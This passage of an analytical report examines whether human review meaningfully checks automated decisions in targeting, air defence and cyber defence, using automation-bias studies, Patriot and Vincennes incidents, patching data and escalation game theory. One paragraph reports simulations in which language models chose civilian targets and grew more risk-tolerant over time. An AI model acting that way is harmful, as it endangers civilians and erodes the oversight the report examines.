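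Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Both percentages are out of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public had an 18.2 per cent chance.

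The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. These figures probably exaggerate the aversion. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The comparison covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and keeping that answer showed no aversion to advice.

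Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, and they took the survey three years after the public did. During practice, they also identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent. The public's score was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI knowledge, age and sex. The experiment could not measure what people miss when a machine gives no warning. The researchers would like to test serving officers and sergeants, who may behave differently from students.

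### When a little knowledge makes people more trusting

The public group came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, which include the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest scores.

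Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Some of the advice was correct, so people were sometimes right to change their answers, and the curve is a better measure of how much they relied on AI than of how often that was a mistake. It also compares different people rather than following the same people as they learned. Still, it gives armies reason to worry that a short introductory course might take sceptical beginners only as far as the level of knowledge at which people trust AI most.

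Both experiments probably make supervision look easier than it is in a headquarters. In the easier rounds, a participant could compare the aircraft with a guide and see who was right. Someone reviewing a building on a target list may have a sharp picture and an old record, and nothing on the screen will show that the building has become a school.

### Patriot crews and trust in software

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Their crews had seconds to decide. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon on technology, found several causes. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the batteries received little information from other radars. The Patriot's operation was also "largely automatic", and crews were "trained to trust the system's software".

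That training suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of this war the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. In an attack by hundreds of missiles, the same error rate would make only a small share of alarms false. A crew's trust in an alarm should therefore depend on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky, as well as on how accurate the software is.

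*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator confirms the target. In those cases, the operator confirmed a target that the system had misidentified. The general in charge of Army air defence later complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

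The same automation also stopped missiles, as the Army intended when it bought the system. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call based their account on several Israeli intelligence sources (Fortune, 2024). *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (Longreads, 2024), an excerpt from that account, says that early in the war officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One source described human reviewers as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was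 a man.

According to reporting summarised by Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*, Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets and had a known error rate of 10 per cent. If that rate applied to the whole list, the list would contain 3,700 mistakes. Checking that each target is male would catch only the women listed by mistake, however carefully an officer did it.

The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, but it disputed this account. In a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it said its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators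 had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they put more weight on how much certainty commanders required before a strike.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the military's statement describes a rule and the anonymous sources describe what they say they did. Records of how long each file was open and how often reviewers rejected a name would be better evidence than either account.

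Another intelligence source had said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", but that depends on the deadline. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock could get through 37,000 names in about ten hours at 20 seconds each, or in 39 days at half an hour each. That is a long time in a war, but it is possible. If commanders wanted to strike sooner, they were choosing to give up some checking for speed.

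### USS Vincennes

People under pressure also make such mistakes when the machine's information is correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off on a scheduled flight. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a climbing aircraft, but the crew reported a fighter descending towards them, and the captain ordered two missiles fired. They brought down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

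The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend and knew an Iraqi jet had hit the *Stark* the year before. Once they expected an attacker, they misread the numbers as confirming one.

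*AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which automate much the same tasks. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system, while the Navy taught Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement. Each approach led to a disaster. An armed force can't make supervision safe simply by telling people to trust the machine less, because the crew of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, needed to trust theirs more.

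### Training and displays

The West Point results are encouraging about training, but the Patriot's later history is less so. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, led the Army's study of how crews had behaved. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts that instructors began to teach crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its identifications. But the Army did not lengthen training much, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. In later tests of new software, similar incidents still occurred, particularly when events did not follow the script.

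Hawley doubts that any training can make people watch a reliable machine attentively for long. One general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Target reviewers are busy all day, but a long run of correct proposals could make them careless too. Hawley wants trainers to use cases in which the right response is not obvious, because crews who only rehearse procedures become as inflexible as the software.

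Better displays might have helped the *Vincennes* crew, and the Pentagon promised to modify them afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Defense Science Board asked for new Patriot displays too. Neither the promise nor the request shows that the new displays worked. Experience with cars suggests that adding warnings is not enough. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to give drivers more prominent alerts while the cars steered themselves, and four months later the American road safety regulator began investigating whether the change was adequate. Too many alerts can also hide the problem, as they did for the pilots of an Air France jet that crashed in 2009 while its computer was warning of a stall.

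Research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin favours designs that make users verify an answer, and finds that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. A targeting display could first show the original photograph and the date of the last check, then the machine's recommendation, so that the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the machine's, as the cadets did.

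### More reviewers or fewer proposals

Adding reviewers is the simplest way to gain time. If *N* targets arrive in a day and a proper check takes *t* minutes, a headquarters needs at least *N* × *t* / 1,440 people on duty. For a 33-minute check, that is 23 people at 1,000 targets a day and 115 at 5,000. Covering three shifts takes about three times as many staff, or 345 at the higher rate. That is still far fewer than the 2,000 people once needed for target identification, so most of the saving in staff would remain.

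A second reviewer for each target helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20 per cent of errors, both will miss only 4 per cent. If both read the same faulty record, they may miss the same errors. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors normally help identify an aircraft, but one such ship still shot down the Iranian airliner.

Cutting the number of proposals gives the existing staff more time to review each one. In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 targets a day, of which 100 are wrong. Commanders then raise the certainty it must reach before proposing a target, and it proposes 500, of which 25 are wrong. Reviewers have twice as long for each proposal and a quarter as many mistakes to find, but the software also no longer proposes 425 good targets. A commander may accept that loss in a long campaign but not when an invasion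 fleet is approaching. The trade-off in a real system would have to be measured in tests.

An armed force can also bar the machine from engaging whole categories of target. In 2003 the coalition controlled the air over Iraq, so almost any aircraft there was friendly. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, asked in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) advised operating the batteries manually. When the threat is ballistic missiles, corridors seem the better remedy, because they protect the aircraft most likely to be shot down by mistake without slowing the crew's response.

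### Deliberate delay

After a Patriot destroyed the Tornado, commanders tried adding a pause. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people would get a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor shot down the F/A-18.

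The pause failed because ending it had the same effect as an order to shoot, and the officer either did not know this or forgot. A safer design would require a separate command to fire after a launcher became ready.

The Air Force then allowed Patriots to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley says this practically removed them from the fight, because a ballistic missile can arrive before the crew gets permission to fire. No more ballistic missiles came, so the war did not show whether the rule would have led to deaths.

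Delaying a strike for human review is easier to justify when the target is a building and the attacker chooses the date. Even then, the delay has to be long enough for the reviewer to check the evidence. Five seconds is enough to notice an ambulance in a photograph, but not to read an intelligence file.

### When a human check is real

Human review is a real check on a machine's decision if the reviewer could find a mistake in the time available and if finding it would stop the action. The reviewer needs evidence other than the machine's own conclusion, the knowledge to interpret that evidence, and a commander who accepts refusals. A slow reviewer only delays a strike that requires approval, but in effect approves one that goes ahead unless someone objects.

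A headquarters can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors among the proposals they review, much as airport security staff are shown fake images of weapons on their scanners. The software would have to block any planted target that a reviewer approved. Finding 45 of 50 planted errors would suggest that the review is a useful check, while finding only two would suggest that it is a formality. The approval rate can't show this, because even careful reviewers should approve nearly everything when nearly all the proposals are good.

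Even good reviewers let more mistakes through as the pace rises. If 5 per cent of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, then 10 bad targets get through on a day with 1,000 proposals, and 50 on a day with 5,000. To keep the number at 10 with 5,000 proposals, the same reviewers would have to catch 96 per cent of the errors, with a fifth of the time for each target.

The planted errors would have to continue throughout a campaign, because software that behaves well at first may not keep doing so. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, since replaced by newer ones. All three chose some civilian targets, from an average of 0.9 strikes per simulation for Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 for Llama 3.1. A score for the models' tolerance for risking civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to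 27.7 in the late ones. A reviewer who had learned to trust the models early on might have checked the later, riskier choices less carefully.

Even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass ballistic missile attack. The human check is then to judge whether the sky is clear enough of friendly aircraft to switch on the automatic mode, and someone has to keep making that judgement while the mode is on.

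## Does cyber defence need automatic response?

An attack on a computer network, like one on a Patriot battery, can unfold faster than the operators can think. Mistakes usually do less harm on a network, so cyber defence should be the easiest place to justify letting machines act alone. Cyber defence also produces far more data than war does.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its owner did not intend, such as reading private files. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. A defender has to install the patch on every machine with the flaw, because an attacker with one exploit needs only one unpatched machine.

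### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Researchers measure time to exploit as the number of days between a flaw becoming public and the first evidence that attackers used it. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, does this for 3,515 flaws, using data from the research company VulnCheck, the exploit database XDB, and the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*, the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021, six days in 2023 and four hours in 2024. By 2025 attackers had a working exploit for most of these flaws before the public knew about them.

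The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has even turned negative. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, puts it at minus 23 hours for 2026. A single flaw exploited well before disclosure can make the average negative. If attackers use one flaw ten days before disclosure and three others one, two and three days after, the average is minus one day, but the median is a day and a half, which leaves some time to patch.

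The fall is probably less steep than it looks. The Clock appears to group flaws by year of disclosure, and a flaw disclosed in 2026 cannot show a 771-day delay until 2028. Slow cases from recent years are therefore still missing, which lowers the recent figures. The 2023 median is more reliable because attackers have had about three years to exploit those flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* attributes the trend to AI, but most of the drop from 771 days to six came before language models could do much of an attacker's work.

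VulnCheck's own count is less dramatic. In 2025 it found the first evidence of attacks on 884 flaws. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* reports that attacks on 28.96 per cent of these began on or before the day the flaw was added to the standard public list. That was up from 24 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. Garrity told the magazine that suppliers had warned the public about some of these flaws before they were listed, so not all of the attacks came as a surprise.

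On these figures, attackers were already using about 256 of the 884 flaws when the entry appeared, so fast patching could at best have limited the damage. For those flaws, defenders need software that recognises and contains an attack before any patch exists. Automatic patching helps mainly with the other 628 or so, which attackers used only after the entry appeared, because a quick patch could have kept them out.

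### How long defenders take

Defenders are much slower. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports that organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024, and that the median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days. These figures cover organisations in general, and government agencies may be faster or slower.

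CISA changed the deadlines for American civilian agencies on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding order that gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for urgency. It has agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can anyone reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Could they automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give them total control of the machine, or only partial control?

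If every answer points to the higher risk, the agency has three days to act and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Less dangerous flaws get two weeks or two months, and the least dangerous can wait for the next planned upgrade. At one large agency, 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day class and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, written by lawyers, calls the three-day deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a patch or some other remedy exists. The deadline is also late by design, because it applies to a flaw only after attackers have started to use it. CISA did not penalise agencies that missed their deadlines under the previous order, from 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A notice from FedRAMP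 (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

The order exempts national security systems and some systems that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run. The new deadlines therefore largely don't apply to the networks most at risk from foreign governments.

### What Mythos changed

Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without a person directing each step. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

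Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the two claims separately. For exploitation, it combined about 15 tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who saw no difference between the two models had often compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute also found a marked improvement, especially in simulated multi-step attacks (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

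The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws found in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that moves data between computers, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos is better mainly at judging which ones are real and serious. That saves defenders a lot of time, because somebody has to check every report.

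Some practitioners thought governments had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model a real advance but said the reaction went beyond what people knew about how its abilities would carry over to the field (Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026)). Early users also found that people still had to direct such models and check their results (Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026)). Both articles date from May, and Anthropic released a slightly stronger successor in June.

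If exploitation has improved more than discovery, the most dangerous period is between a patch's release and its installation, when the flaw's existence is public knowledge. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force defenders to patch much faster.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency patches for two flaws that AI had helped to find. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a web server.

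Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). By the morning of 26 October, one Dutch laboratory's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

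Very few of the attempts seem to have worked. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October, although Japan's banks went offline (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A researcher at the AI company Perplexity then recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had set up in a way that made the attack easier. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by the afternoon of 26 October.

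Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of a disaster does not settle the question, because attackers cannot use these flaws to break into patched servers. But Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and there were no reports of attackers taking those over in bulk. The difficulty of the attack probably protected many unpatched sites.

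That protection might not have lasted. By 25 October the security company Trail of Bits had a working exploit, which it kept private. Its chief executive later said the exploit worked against ordinary server settings. If so, one skilled team needed no more than four days after the patch to build it. A three-day deadline would have been just fast enough against a team like that, but an organisation that took the median 43 days would have been exposed for more than five weeks.

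### What hurried patching can break

Several large systems failed in the middle of November. Microsoft's email and office services went down on the 11th, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration on the 13th kept American flights on the ground for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on the 16th. On the 17th the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, lost an internal network that carries classified messages.

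Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's outage happened because patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA said only that the network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. The Associated Press reported both statements in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Both could be true, since staff often install patches during planned maintenance. The agency's most important functions kept working, according to Outlook India's *'When You're Big And Powerful, Things Happen'* (2026).

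Haste explains the other failures less well. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, so a slow rollout had not exposed the fault. Clayton himself told Congress that nothing suggested the outages were related. Even at the NSA, the failure came 27 days after PHP released its patch. That should have been enough time to test the patch on a spare system first, unless too many other patches were waiting.

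A surge in software patches may well have caused recent tech outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One person spending an hour testing each fix would need 30 working weeks. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

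Most flaws do not justify that risk. Of about 100,000 that became public in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4 per cent, by mid-November. Nobody can be sure which flaws attackers will choose, but CISA's four questions are a reasonable way to guess. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepts that faster patching may cause more outages but still calls the pace vital (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Clayton also expects more disruption (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*).

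### Which responses a machine can make alone

Some damage happens too fast for any patch or analyst to prevent. If malicious code doubles the number of infected computers every five minutes, an analyst who takes half an hour to disconnect the first one will find 64 infected, and one who takes an hour will find 4,096. Software that disconnects the first computer within ten seconds stops the attack before it spreads to a second.

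The same software will also make mistakes. If it wrongly disconnects one computer in 2,000 each day, a network of 20,000 loses ten a day until somebody reconnects them. That is a tolerable price for ordinary office machines. It would not be for the server that checks everybody's password, or for a computer that runs a radar. Because a wrong action is so much easier to undo in some cases than in others, the sensible division of work looks roughly like this:

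| Response | Effect of a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Block a suspicious request** | A visitor sees an error message | Software |
| **Isolate an ordinary computer** | One person cannot work for a while | Software, up to a fixed number an hour |
| **Install a patch** | Machines may fail to restart | Software, on a few machines at a time |
| **Undo a recent change** | An old flaw may return | Software, with a notice to staff |
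| **Shut down shared infrastructure** | Thousands of people lose a service | A person |
| **Strike back at the attacker** | A stranger's computer may suffer, and a government may retaliate | A person with political authority |

Blocking worked well against the PHP flaws. The security company CrowdSec had a filter in place three hours and 47 minutes before the patch came out, and the filter stopped requests from 17 addresses before the flaws were on the public list (CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026)). CrowdSec sells the filter and supplied the figures, but the example shows how automatic defence can protect a server while its owner tests the patch.

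The hourly limit on isolation matters because an attacker could fake signs of infection on thousands of machines to make the defender's own software disconnect them. Once the software reaches the limit, a person has to decide whether the attack is real.

An agency can release a patch quickly and still partly test it. With 10,000 machines, it could update 100, wait two hours, update another 1,000, wait two more hours, and then update the rest. The waiting adds four hours, which fits within a three-day deadline, and a patch that stops every machine it reaches from restarting would disable only the first 100. A rarer fault that affects one machine in a thousand has about a 10 per cent chance of showing up among the first 100, and a 67 per cent chance by the time 1,100 have the patch. A defect like Microsoft's, which did no visible harm for months, would go undetected in both stages.

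Automatically removing a faulty PHP patch brings back the flaw it fixed, so the software should turn on a filter at the same time. Automatic removal also works only if the machine still starts, and some of the government's systems had failed to start.

Shutting down a shared system can cause the same disruption as an attack. The American flight stoppage was an accident, but software that cut off the same network because of a false alarm would have grounded the same aircraft. A person might still choose to shut the system down if an intruder were about to take control.

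Striking back is the hardest response to automate safely, because attackers often work through computers they have taken over from other people. The PHP attempts came from 70 countries, and hitting every source would have meant attacking machines in all of them, perhaps including hospitals and schools. Finding out what happened also takes time, and automatic retaliation would be over long before investigators could correct an early finding. On 23 October, researchers at Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but they withdrew the statement two days later because they could not confirm it. The doubt was only about how the intruder got in, which is usually easier to establish than who the intruder was.

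### How much of this applies to weapons

Automatic response on a network mostly changes the defender's own property. An organisation that disconnects its own laptop by mistake suffers the disruption itself and can reconnect the laptop, while most weapons act on other people. The closest military equivalent to isolating a device is a warship's gun firing at a missile, since the gun is meant to fire only at something about to hit the ship. But if it shoots down an airliner by mistake, the harm cannot be undone.

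Cyber defenders can also learn much faster how often their software is wrong, because they see more cases. One laboratory saw tens of thousands of attempted PHP attacks in less than a week, whereas Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month in 2003. An agency can also try a patch on 1 per cent of its machines first, but no similar small trial would show a commander whether the target of a strike is a school.

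The lessons about patching apply to weapons too, because weapons also run on software. An army could update a quarter of its air-defence batteries at a time, leaving the others on the old version until the first group had worked for a day or two. If the update failed, the other batteries would still work. Updating all the batteries in one night would be faster, but an enemy who knew the date could plan an attack for that night.

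A limit on the number of automatic actions is harder to transfer from cyber defence to missile defence. Software that may isolate only 50 computers an hour can wait for a person to approve more, though the delay will allow some extra infections. If a ship's defences had to stop for approval after firing four interceptors, passing airliners would be safer, but a fifth missile might arrive before the captain answered.

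## Does faster automated decision-making make war harder to stop?

When a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile, the exchange may end there. The outcome is harder to predict if the other side also has automatic systems, because each system may treat the other's response as a new attack. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, calls the worst outcome a "flash war", a war that machines start or widen before people understand what is happening. Nobody has recorded a flash war, so the evidence comes from a stock-market crash, wargames, simulations and past false alarms.

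### How speed could start or widen a war

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a textbook about flies. One program set its price slightly below the rival's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above. Neither rule was absurd by itself, but together they raised the price every round until it passed $23 million.

Two weapon systems could interact in the same way. If each answered an attack with 20 per cent more force than it received, the 20th reply would be 38 times as strong as the first attack (1.2²⁰ ≈ 38). Reaching that point would take just over three minutes if each reply took ten seconds, and nearly three weeks if each took a day. If each reply were 20 per cent weaker instead, the fighting would almost die out. Whether the fighting grows depends on the size of the replies, and faster replies leave leaders less time to notice that it is growing.

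Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, applied this worry to drone swarms in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). A military can test its own swarm, but it can't test how that swarm will interact with an enemy's. Altmann and Sauer feared that a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket's exhaust, or a simple malfunction, could set off an exchange of fire. If a person who doubted the alarm needed two minutes to check it, and each reply took ten seconds, the swarms would have made 12 replies before the check was finished.

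In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz put more weight on fear. A government that thinks it could lose a war quickly has a stronger reason to strike first, even if it would rather not fight. Its rival can reason the same way, and each side's preparations then seem to confirm the other's fears.

Machines may also miss signals of restraint. When a captain turns away after a warning shot, software might record only a change of course. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, judged that machines will probably understand such signals less well than people do, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

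When both governments want to stop fighting, they still have to reach their forces. In January 1815, British and American armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators signed a peace treaty, because the news had not crossed the Atlantic. An autonomous weapon with a jammed radio could miss a ceasefire order in the same way. The think tank CNAS (2021) warned that if combat becomes too fast for people to keep up, they might lose control of escalation and find the war harder to end.

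### The flash crash and the missing referee

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate based on overall trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This increased trading volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, and some shares sold for a cent.

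The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares. Under current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index usually stops trading across the American stock market for 15 minutes.

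A five-second pause could work because all trading in those contracts went through one exchange, which could stop everyone at once. Scharre points out in *Army of None* (2018) that war has no referee to call a time-out. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire if none of its five permanent members vetoes it, but it cannot switch off anyone's weapons. Unlike a trade, the sinking of a ship also cannot be cancelled afterwards.

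A state could build a pause into its own systems, but if its enemy did not do the same, the pause would give the enemy time to attack.

### Why both sides might delegate and regret it

A simple game shows the problem. Two rivals each choose whether to keep human review of attacks or delegate them to machines. In this invented example, an accidental war would cost each side 100 points. Its probability is 1 per cent if both keep review, 2 per cent if one delegates and 5 per cent if both do. A side that delegates alone gains a military advantage worth 3 points, and its slower rival loses 6. Subtracting the expected cost of accidental war gives these results:

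| | B keeps review | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −8, B: +1 |
| **A delegates** | A: +1, B: −8 | A: −5, B: −5 |

If B keeps review, A gets +1 by delegating and −1 by keeping review. If B delegates, A gets −5 by delegating and −8 by keeping review. A therefore does better by delegating in either case. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get −5, although each would get −1 if both kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

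A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first blow, for example with missiles on submarines the enemy cannot find. It can change the outcome by making a faster opponent less frightening. Suppose it cuts the gain from delegating alone to half a point and the slower side's loss to one point. Delegating alone then gives −1.5, worse than the −1 from mutual review. Keeping review against a delegating rival gives −3, better than the −5 from delegating too. Each side should therefore keep review whatever the other does.

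AI might undermine that protection. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. But they think even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

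Verification can also change the choice. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors discover secret delegation early enough for the other side to delegate as well. The expected value of cheating is then (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−5), or 1 − 6*q*, compared with −1 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is the better choice only if *q* is below one third, so inspectors can deter it without catching every case.

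Governments might struggle to reach an agreement requiring human approval for attacks, because compliance would be hard to verify. During the Cold War, arms-control inspectors could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable physical test. A drone that waits for approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and an engineer could change the software after the inspectors leave.

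The answer also depends on the risk of an accident. If mutual delegation carried a 10 per cent risk, its payoff would be −10, and a state facing a delegating rival would do better to keep review and accept −8. A government that underestimates the danger may therefore delegate when it should not. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so researchers have studied how people and machines behave in invented crises.

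### RAND's game with thinking machines

RAND's report describes a wargame in which people played China, the United States and American allies, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. According to the Japanese Sasakawa Peace Foundation's move-by-move account of the game, Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic. China watched without attacking. Later, following its AI's advice, it sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players.

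After the blockade failed, China tried to stop Japanese ships from leaving port and sank an unmanned cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt Chinese submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China responded with a full missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

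RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the war game. But in the foundation's account, the important steps seem to have been human choices. China's players may have thought that sinking an unmanned ship carried little risk, and their opponents misread China's intentions. The game is better evidence that machines can confuse an opponent and make a first attack seem low-risk than that they can start a war in seconds.

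RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China's moves. One game cannot show how often that would happen, and other players might have stopped after the cargo ship.

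### Language models in simulated crises

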